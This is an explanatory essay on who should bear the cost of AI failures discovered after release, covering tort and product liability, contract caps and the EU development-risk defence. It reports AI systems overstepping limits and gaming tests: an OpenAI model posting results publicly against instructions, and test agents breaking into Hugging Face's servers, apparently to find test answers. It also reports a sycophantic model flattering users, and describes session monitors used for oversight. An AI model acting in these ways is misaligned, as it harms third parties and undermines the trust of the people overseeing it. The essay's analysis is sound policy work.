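# Who should pay for AI failures discovered only after release

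## Iterative deployment and the basic rules on who pays for harm

AI companies test a new model before they release it and keep finding faults in it afterwards. Some faults are discovered only when the model harms someone, whether a paying user or a stranger who never used it. Courts and legislators then have to decide who bears the loss. They can leave it with the injured person or move it to the company that trained the model, the business that offered it, an insurer or the public. Makers of medicines and machines have long faced the same problem. The problem is especially pointed for AI because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes release as one of its ways of finding the faults that tests miss.

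In iterative deployment, a developer (the company that trains a model and controls its updates) releases a system in stages, watches how it behaves in use, and corrects it before wider release. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, has argued that the company was already doing this with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it released in increments, sharing lessons at each step (Fortune, 2025).

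### Why release in order to learn

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, set out in its March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, rests on the view that AI capability grows step by step. On this view, each system is similar enough to the next that its failures are instructive, so a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. If powerful AI instead arrived in one sudden leap, developers would learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one and could only rehearse for it.

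The other main reason for gradual release is that it lets people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", in the words of OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than humans.) On this reasoning, a weak model that fails does limited damage, and the developer applies the lesson to the stronger one. The alternative is a single release of something very capable, with one chance to get it right.

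Experience with early models gave the argument some support. When OpenAI first opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020, it began with a small group and prepared for political disinformation, the misuse it feared most. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations, and staff came to think that short messages might be the greater risk. Laboratory testing was unlikely to correct their first guess, because the error was in what they had thought to test for. OpenAI later wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023)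 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

Testing before release also misses some failures because they are too rare to show up in the conversations tested. OpenAI now previews a model's behaviour by taking recent real conversations, deleting the older model's reply and having the new model write its own. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations. The typical prediction of how often a model would misbehave was within a factor of 1.5 of the rate later observed, though the worst errors were nearer tenfold. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a trial of a million has roughly a one-in-ten chance of showing it even once, but a service handling a hundred million conversations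 a day would produce it about ten times daily. Developers can search for such failures by deliberately attacking the model, but they have to guess where to look. People also change how they use a model once it becomes more capable, so old conversations are an imperfect guide to new ones.

The low-stakes argument will not hold indefinitely, as OpenAI has partly conceded. In the 2023 essay, it allowed that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and said it would then change its plans significantly. By September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wanted all leading developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz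 had accepted iterative deployment for the models of the time, subject to proper precautions, but thought it worthwhile only if the developer uses it in part to decide when to stop. He also distinguished closed deployment, where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can switch it off, from open deployment, where anyone can download a copy. This distinction matters for liability because a developer that has given out copies can learn from a failure without being able to correct it everywhere.

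### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a recent example of iterative deployment. After running its usual evaluations on a model built to work on its own for very long periods, OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. The model then did things that the evaluations had not caught. Earlier models had tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside what its users had allowed. In one case it was instructed to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it also published them on a public website.

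OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions over long sessions, and that training it to remember them kept it behaving as intended for longer. OpenAI also stopped relying on checks of single actions, because steps that each looked acceptable could together produce something no user would have approved. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed earlier sessions with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

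OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw the model. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it also justifies releasing products. However, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, also found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

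The episode supports only a narrower kind of deployment than public release. The people who met the failures were OpenAI's own staff, who had agreed to work with an experimental system, and OpenAI bore most of the cost. Even so, some effects reached people outside the company. The model published an improved result in a public contest for training small language models quickly, and although OpenAI soon closed the entry, other contestants had already seen it and built on it. They benefited, but a different failure could as easily have harmed them.

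### The parties and the costs

Besides the developer, a deployer, a user or a third party can end up with the cost of a failure. A deployer is a business that offers or uses the model in its own product or service. A user is a person who works with the model directly. A third party is someone who neither used the model nor agreed to any terms. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and offers it to the public through ChatGPT. Policy papers sometimes use finer categories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, lists services that only host and run models separately.

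Suppose a bookkeeping company (the deployer) builds an assistant on a developer's model, and a shopkeeper (the user) uses it to settle bills. The assistant deletes the order records on the server of a wholesaler (a third party). The wholesaler loses a week of orders, which is a financial loss, and pays a technician to restore the records, which is a clean-up cost. If the wholesaler supplies a hospital and a patient goes without medicine, there is also an injury. The developer has to find out why the model deleted the records and then retrain or restrict it, which is the cost of correction.

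Developers tend to bear the cost of correcting a model even without a legal rule, because nobody else can change it. These costs can be large. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that OpenAI uses in development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and a spokesperson said that the company would not pass the expense directly to customers. The developer gets a better model for this money, while the wholesaler gets nothing for the lost week.

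### How the law moves a loss

The person who suffers a loss bears it unless some rule shifts it to someone else. The traditional reasons for this are practical and moral. Lawsuits are expensive, and people can often insure themselves against misfortune more cheaply than the state can redistribute it. It also seems unfair to make someone pay for an accident that no sensible person would have foreseen. A contract can shift a loss, as when a deployer's agreement with a developer settles who pays for errors. The wholesaler has no contract with either of them and must rely on tort law, which provides remedies for harm that one person causes another.

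State courts develop most tort law in the United States. The Congressional Research Service identifies at least three purposes of tort law in its *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023): compensating people for injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Punishment has little to do with a failure that nobody could have known about, so the argument over such failures is mainly about compensation and deterrence.

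Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver looks at a phone instead of the road and hits someone. The injured person has to prove that the driver owed a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. The causal link must also be close enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses such as lost revenue. The wholesaler's lost orders may fall into this category. The foreseeability requirement is a more serious obstacle to AI claims, because a developer that tested carefully and released in stages can reply that nobody could have anticipated the failure.

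The wholesaler can partly answer this by pointing out that OpenAI openly says its tests will miss things, so a developer in its position does foresee that something will go wrong. But reasonable care means guarding against dangers one can identify, and a general expectation of trouble calls for few precautions beyond those a careful developer already takes, such as limited access and close monitoring. On that view, the developer's position worsens only once it learns of the failure and leaves it uncorrected. People harmed after that have a claim that the first victims may lack, because the first victims are harmed after release but before enough is known for the failure to count as discoverable.

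Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The common law has long applied it to straying cattle. A farmer whose cows get into a neighbour's field and eat the crop must pay for the crop, however sound the fence was. Under a similar rule, the wholesaler would need to show only that the model caused the loss and that the rule covered that kind of loss, not that the developer had been careless.

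Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. For example, a kettle's handle might snap off, spilling boiling water on a dinner guest. The guest did not buy the kettle, but product liability covers injury to "a buyer or third party" (Congressional Research Service, *Products Liability*, 2014). In its standard American form, the claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. One reason courts have given for this rule is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, better than the person it injures.

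Product liability is strict, but it applies only if the product is defective. If a guest knocks over a kettle that has no defect, the maker owes nothing. Much therefore depends on what counts as a defect and which exceptions the law allows. Some exceptions can cover failures discovered only after release. EU law, for instance, has a development-risk defence, which excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

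### Whether to release, and who should pay

OpenAI's arguments for iterative deployment all concern whether it is wise to release a model in order to learn. Who should pay when a release harms someone is a separate question, and the company's 2025 statement doesn't mention compensation, though it includes a principle of shared responsibility for advancing safety. People often confuse the two questions, assuming that a developer should owe nothing if the release was reasonable, or that it must have done something wrong if it has to pay.

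An old American case separates the question of who was at fault from the question of who pays. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each rope as it wore through, while the waves threw the hull against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the crew had shown good judgment and prudent seamanship. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The court drew a comparison with a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but must pay for it when he can afford to. Judge Lewis, in dissent, treated the two questions as one, reasoning that if the master had taken due care, he was not at fault and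 the damage was an inevitable accident.

The majority's reasoning only partly fits AI. The court added that the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, so liability depended on the deliberate choice to let a known piece of property take the damage. The crew knew whose dock it was and could see what was happening to it. A developer that releases a model chooses to run a risk, and may be confident that some failure will follow, but it does not know what the failure will be or whom it will hurt. It is also trying to prevent the harm, and can learn as much from a near miss as from actual harm. An unforeseen AI failure therefore falls somewhere between keeping the ship at the dock and having a storm throw it there, so the case does not settle who should pay.

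People who approve of staged release can still disagree about who should pay for the harm it does. Some may want the developer to pay for all of it, as a cost of doing business. Others may want a public fund to pay, on the ground that everybody benefits from finding failures early. People disagree much less about reckless releases than careful ones, since negligence already makes the reckless developer liable, at least for the kinds of loss it covers.

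## Failures found after release and who has paid for them

Whether a release counts as careful depends largely on what the developer knew beforehand or could have found out, and recent failures differ on this point. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT that some of its own testers had found odd. Families of people who killed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing the company and accuse it of cutting its testing short. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's servers during an internal test. In a hypothetical case where nobody made an obvious mistake, a chatbot gives a dangerous answer so rarely that a careful developer would probably miss it. All the real cases involve OpenAI, so they are a poor guide to how often other companies' models fail.

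### The flattery case

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of sound answers. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The fault arose in reinforcement learning, where an answer's score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

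Before most users saw the update, it did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it early seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although the company's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model and judge how it behaves, reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update.

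By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with existing methods, and it started adding such a test to its process right afterwards, so in that sense the failure was discoverable before release. It is less clear that the company was negligent. Testers who spend long enough with a new model will nearly always find something odd, and a developer that delayed a release for every such remark would release very little. But these remarks came from the people OpenAI relied on to notice problems that its quantitative tests did not catch. A court would have to decide how much weight a reasonable developer gives to their hunches.

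OpenAI paid for the rollback, the investigation and the new tests. Users bore any losses from acting on the model's encouragement, which nobody has estimated well. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one in a million of them to make an expensive mistake, that would be 500 people. Hardly any of them could prove it, because someone who quits a job after an enthusiastic reply from a chatbot might have quit anyway, so their losses would go uncompensated and no lawsuit would reveal them.

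### The suicide cases

Cause is just as hard to prove when someone dies, but bereaved families have more reason to try. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattery update, so the update played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and they want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for vulnerable users.

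Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence, citing its memory for personal details and its habit of affirming whatever the user felt, and that it drew Adam away from relatives who might have helped him. The complaint also objects to changes in OpenAI's instructions to its models. The early ChatGPT refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instructed the model to stay in such conversations and help users feel heard, without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then grew, by the lawyers' count, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal may turn away someone in crisis, but that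 would not explain why the conversations went on for so long.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the family's claim that Altman moved the launch date forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". The family also alleges that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults), according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. In a later suit, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a single week.

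OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the family's suit, the company blamed his misuse of the product and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Even if the families prove that OpenAI rushed, they may also have to show that the missing weeks would have revealed the danger, which is uncertain. A developer would learn little about conversations that run for months from a test made up of short exchanges, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. More weeks of the same tests might have found nothing, though tests with very long simulated conversations might have found a good deal. The Raine family's lawyers avoid much of this difficulty by calling the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". On their account, the case is about a danger OpenAI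 already knew of.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 California state suits against OpenAI, despite one plaintiffs' lawyer's objections, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* gives the proceeding's formal title, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. By December 1, 2026, the number had reached 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product, since OpenAI calls it a service, to which product liability would not apply.

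One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Whatever excuse OpenAI had for failures in early 2025, it had known of the Raine family's allegations for eight months when Mathias died. If ChatGPT contributed to both deaths, Mathias could not count as one of the first victims, as Adam Raine might.

Some of the people killed never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates have sued, in separate courts, and OpenAI failed to end his estate's suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In September 2026 lawyers filed 30 suits for victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where the attacker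 killed eight people and wounded dozens. The suits allege that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to The Guardian (2026). Because these victims are third parties, a court cannot reject their claims on the ground that they chose to rely on a chatbot.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated but separate complaints in October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare the October complaints to the states' earlier claims against Meta over teenagers and social media. Civil penalties in such suits usually go to the state, so a win would punish OpenAI but might not compensate any families.

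OpenAI has paid for lawyers and for product changes, such as the parental controls it added in September 2025. Until a court rules or the company settles, the families bear the deaths and the resulting costs. In Tumbler Ridge, the public pays part of the expense because Canada's public health insurance covers hospital treatment for the wounded. These cases are unlikely to produce a reliable total soon, because the suits cover only people who found a lawyer and companies often keep settlements confidential.

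### The Hugging Face case

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, so strictly speaking the failure came before release. The question of who should pay still applies, because a company with no part in the test was harmed before OpenAI knew anything was wrong.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, testified to the Senate that about 10,000 agents took part in the test and roughly 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

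The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and was still checking whether any customer or partner data had been exposed. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes unauthorised access to several computer networks, ending in the days-long attack on Hugging Face.

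OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test. According to *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Exploits Hugging Face Data Pipeline*, an account by the security company Rescana, the intrusion began on July 11, and Hugging Face contained it on July 13 and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found supporting evidence in its own logs on July 18 and 19, and the two companies began talking directly on July 20. By the time OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face had stopped the agents and somebody had alerted the FBI, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted.

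OpenAI's own technical report makes this delay harder to excuse. In it, OpenAI concluded that the system-level guardrails it uses in production, which it had not applied to this test, would have detected the incident as unsafe. It may have had a reason to remove some restrictions, since a test can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. But a developer can monitor a model closely without restricting it.

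Hugging Face bore the immediate cost of the clean-up. It detected, stopped and investigated the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools, before it could have sought payment from OpenAI. It also supplied most of the early public explanation. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures in late July. OpenAI later published a detailed technical report, paid for a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to a company statement in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI also bore the cost of pausing some of its training.

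No trustworthy figure exists for Hugging Face's loss. *After AI cyberattack* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive demanded $100 million from OpenAI. The claim is unconfirmed, and a demand made within days of an attack is a poor measure of the loss.

The lawsuits over the incident mostly concern OpenAI's conduct. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. According to Liu, OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

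California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. He argues that OpenAI chose to test models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give his office full details. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply makes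 it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

Bonta is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, and the return of money that people and organisations lost. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim for damages or reach a settlement to recover the wages it paid its engineers to deal with the break-in. California's unfair competition statute lets a court restore money or property that the defendant acquired through the unfair practice, and OpenAI did not acquire those wages.

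Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California would at least know whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI, but that the law would be much less useful against an agent with no traceable owner. Senators have proposed a bill to make companies liable when their agents hack others, but the harder problem of identifying the company would remain.

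### The rare-failure case

In each of these cases, somebody can point to a warning that OpenAI missed or a precaution it skipped. An invented example is more useful for a failure that careful testing would probably miss, because we can choose the numbers.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine once in 2 million conversations. Before release, the developer tests it on 300,000 conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use. The chance that the test misses the fault is (1 − 1/2,000,000)^300,000, or about 86%. If the chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day after release, it will recommend a dangerous dose about five times a day.

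The developer could run a bigger test. If the fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of missing it in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the developer needs that figure to be 5%. For small *p*, this gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At a failure rate of one in 2 million, the test needs about 6 million conversations.

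The same equation leads to what statisticians call the rule of three. If a test of *n* conversations has no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a model with a higher rate would get through the test without a failure less than one time in twenty. A perfect score on 300,000 conversations therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one in 100,000. At 10 million conversations a day, a chatbot with that perfect score could still give nearly 100 dangerous answers daily.

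| Conversations tested | Chance of missing a one-in-2-million fault | Highest rate still plausible after a perfect score | Dangerous answers per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 86% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1.3 million | 52% | 1 in 433,000 | 23 |
| 2 million | 37% | 1 in 667,000 | 15 |
| 6 million | 5% | 1 in 2 million | 5 |

These figures overstate how well the test works, because they hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones and whoever marks the answers recognises every dangerous dose. The second condition is hard to meet, since the right dose can depend on a patient's weight, kidneys and other medicines.

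OpenAI's 2026 work on simulating deployment helps with the first assumption because it uses real conversations. A simulation the size of that study, shown in the second row of the table, would be roughly as likely to miss the dosage fault as to find it, and the fault is much rarer than anything OpenAI expects the method to measure. But a developer that suspects where the danger lies can do much better by choosing which conversations to replay. If one conversation in 500 concerns dosage and all the dangerous answers occur there, the fault appears in one of every 4,000 dosage conversations, so replaying 12,000 of them gives a 95% chance of catching it. To collect those 12,000, the developer would have to sort through about 6 million old conversations, which is less than a day's traffic.

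A method like this could make more failures discoverable before release, leaving the developer with fewer it could call unforeseeable. But it works only for dangers that someone has thought of. Medical doses are an obvious thing to check, but in 2024 a developer might not have thought to check what happens when a lonely teenager sends the model hundreds of messages a day.

Gradual release does not solve the problem either. If the developer offers the chatbot to 1% of its users for a week, it handles about 700,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing no dangerous answer is still about 70%. The developer will most likely discover the fault only after full release, and even then slowly. Most people who receive a bad answer will notice that it looks wrong or check the packet. If one in a hundred is injured, someone is harmed about every 20 days, and the developer hears of it only if the patient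 or a doctor connects the injury with the chatbot.

Once the developer hears of the fault, it pays to correct the model. The patient loses wages and suffers pain, and the patient, an insurer or a public health service pays for the treatment. A few real suits resemble this case. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* concerns a man who says the chatbot's advice made him delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. These two suits don't establish how often ChatGPT gives such advice, because the fault could be extremely rare, or common but seldom traced.

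### How contracts shift the costs

Developers have good reason to use contracts to settle liability questions that the courts have left open. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. A contract lets a developer settle part of this question before anything goes wrong, at least with the people who sign it.

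OpenAI's 2025 terms of use for individuals limited its liability in several ways. The company offered its services "as is", meaning it did not promise that they would work properly, so a user misled by the flattery update would struggle to argue that OpenAI had broken its contract. The terms also capped what OpenAI would owe at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and someone using the free version at most $100. Either amount would cover less than 1% of the patient's $40,000 hospital bill in the rare-failure case.

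The terms also stopped users from combining their claims and sent most disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury. Users could opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but few people read terms that closely. Arbitration changes who pays mainly through the cost of bringing a claim, because hardly anyone will spend months pursuing a few hundred dollars alone, even if thousands of people have lost the same amount. Arbitration also helps explain why there is so little evidence on losses, since hearings are private and their outcomes rarely reach the press.

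These clauses do not always hold. American courts generally refuse to apply liability caps when a defective product injures a person, but this helps a chatbot's user only if the chatbot counts as a product. California lets minors disown most of their contracts, which weakens any clause applied to a teenager. Parents who sue over their own loss can also argue that they never agreed to anything. So far, the suicide cases are proceeding in open court. Companies connected with a developer cannot always rely on its terms either. A federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, to arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*), but did dismiss an antitrust claim. OpenAI still cited its terms in its answer to the Raine family. Those terms forbade people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and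 made users accept the service at their own risk. Even if a court would enforce such a clause, that does not settle whether the user's agreement makes it fair to leave the loss there.

Business customers have less legal protection against harsh terms, and more money can be at stake. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 capped each side's liability, with some exceptions, at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the bookkeeping company pays a developer $5,000 a month for the model behind its assistant. If the assistant ruins its clients' accounts and the clients recover $2 million from the company, it can recover at most $60,000 from the developer under the same cap. Its insurer may pay some of the rest, but only if the policy covers mistakes by AI.

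Under the same 2023 terms, business customers had to indemnify OpenAI (cover its legal losses) for claims arising from the applications they built. OpenAI in turn promised to defend them against claims that its services infringed copyrights and other intellectual property. It was ready to carry the risk of copyright suits, which it could estimate because it knew how it had trained its models, but it could not foresee everything that thousands of businesses would do with them.

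Banks face a similar choice when clients let AI agents make payments. A bank's terms can treat any instruction from a client's agent as the client's own. If a shopkeeper's agent then pays the same bill twice, or pays a fraudster, the shopkeeper has to recover the money. American rules for consumer accounts lean partly the same way. A payment does not normally count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, as when someone lends a friend a bank card. Software is not a person under those rules, so a consumer could argue that this exception does not apply to an agent. The shopkeeper could not use that argument, because the rules do not cover business accounts.

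Contracts have the least effect on people who never agreed to them. The wholesaler whose records the assistant deleted never accepted a liability cap or an arbitration clause, and neither did Hugging Face in relation to OpenAI's test or the families in Tumbler Ridge. They can sue the developer for the full loss if tort law gives them a claim. But if the wholesaler wins $200,000 from the developer, an indemnity can let the developer demand that sum from the bookkeeping company, which had no way to find the fault in the model and may not have the money.

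## The development-risk defence and what it excuses

Contract terms protect a developer much less in the European Union, at least when a defective product injures someone. Article 12 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the EU's product liability directive, bars a maker from limiting or excluding its liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect on such a claim. But if the claim concerned a failure that its tests missed, a developer would probably try the development-risk defence first.

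EU rules adopted in 2024 replace the 1985 directive for products supplied after December 9, 2026. Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the directive. The new rules count it as one and keep the development-risk defence in a revised form, so the older cases are still a guide to how courts will treat a developer that argues it could not have discovered a defect.

### How the defence entered the directive

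The directive followed the thalidomide disaster. A German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative, and pregnant women took it for nausea. About 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations, according to Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*. In most European countries at the time, people who sued a manufacturer had to prove it was at fault. Few could, because outsiders cannot see how a company makes and tests its products.

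The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive relating to the approximation of the laws* (1976) would have made a manufacturer pay "whether or not he knew or could have known of the defect". The Commission thought that consumers would otherwise carry the risk of dangers discovered only in use. A manufacturer could spread the expected cost of claims among all its customers by raising its prices. The Commission expected such cases to be extremely rare, and it proposed to cap a manufacturer's liability at 25 million units of account (a forerunner of the euro) for all the injuries caused by one defect. Liability would end after ten years, and the Commission was willing to treat dangers discovered later as general hazards of life.

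Industry and some governments thought this went too far. In 1979 the Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, warned that insuring unforeseeable risks would be expensive and could inhibit innovation. The European Parliament proposed an exemption for defects that nobody could have detected. The Commission replied that an exemption would make the consumer "bear the risk of the unknown".

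The governments compromised in 1985. Under Article 7(e) of the directive, a maker escapes liability if it proves that, when it supplied the product, scientific and technical knowledge did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". Article 15 lets any member state withhold this defence. It also required the Council, where national ministers meet, to decide after ten years whether to repeal Article 7(e). The Council never repealed it.

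The defence matters only once the injured person has proved the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the maker presented it, how people could be expected to use it and when it went into circulation. A product is not defective just because a better one comes out later.

### Which countries dropped it

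Five of the 15 countries then in the EU had wholly or partly dropped the defence by about 2003, according to *The Directive 85/374/EEC*, workshop slides from Fondazione Rosselli, a research institute in Turin.

| Country | Products for which the defence was unavailable |
|---|---|
| Finland | All products |
| Luxembourg | All products |
| Spain | Medicines, food and blood products |
| France | Products derived from the human body |
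| Germany | Medicines, which have their own liability statute |

Most of the partial exclusions cover products that people swallow or receive into their bloodstream, where a hidden danger can injure thousands before anyone notices. France also tried to deny the defence to a maker that learned of a defect within ten years and did too little about it, but the European Court of Justice rejected that condition in 2002.

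Producers in Luxembourg predicted that losing the defence would hold back research and discourage imports. The Rosselli researchers found no lawsuit in either Finland or Luxembourg in which the lack of the defence had made a difference. This may be because the risk is small, or only because the two countries are too small to have produced such a case.

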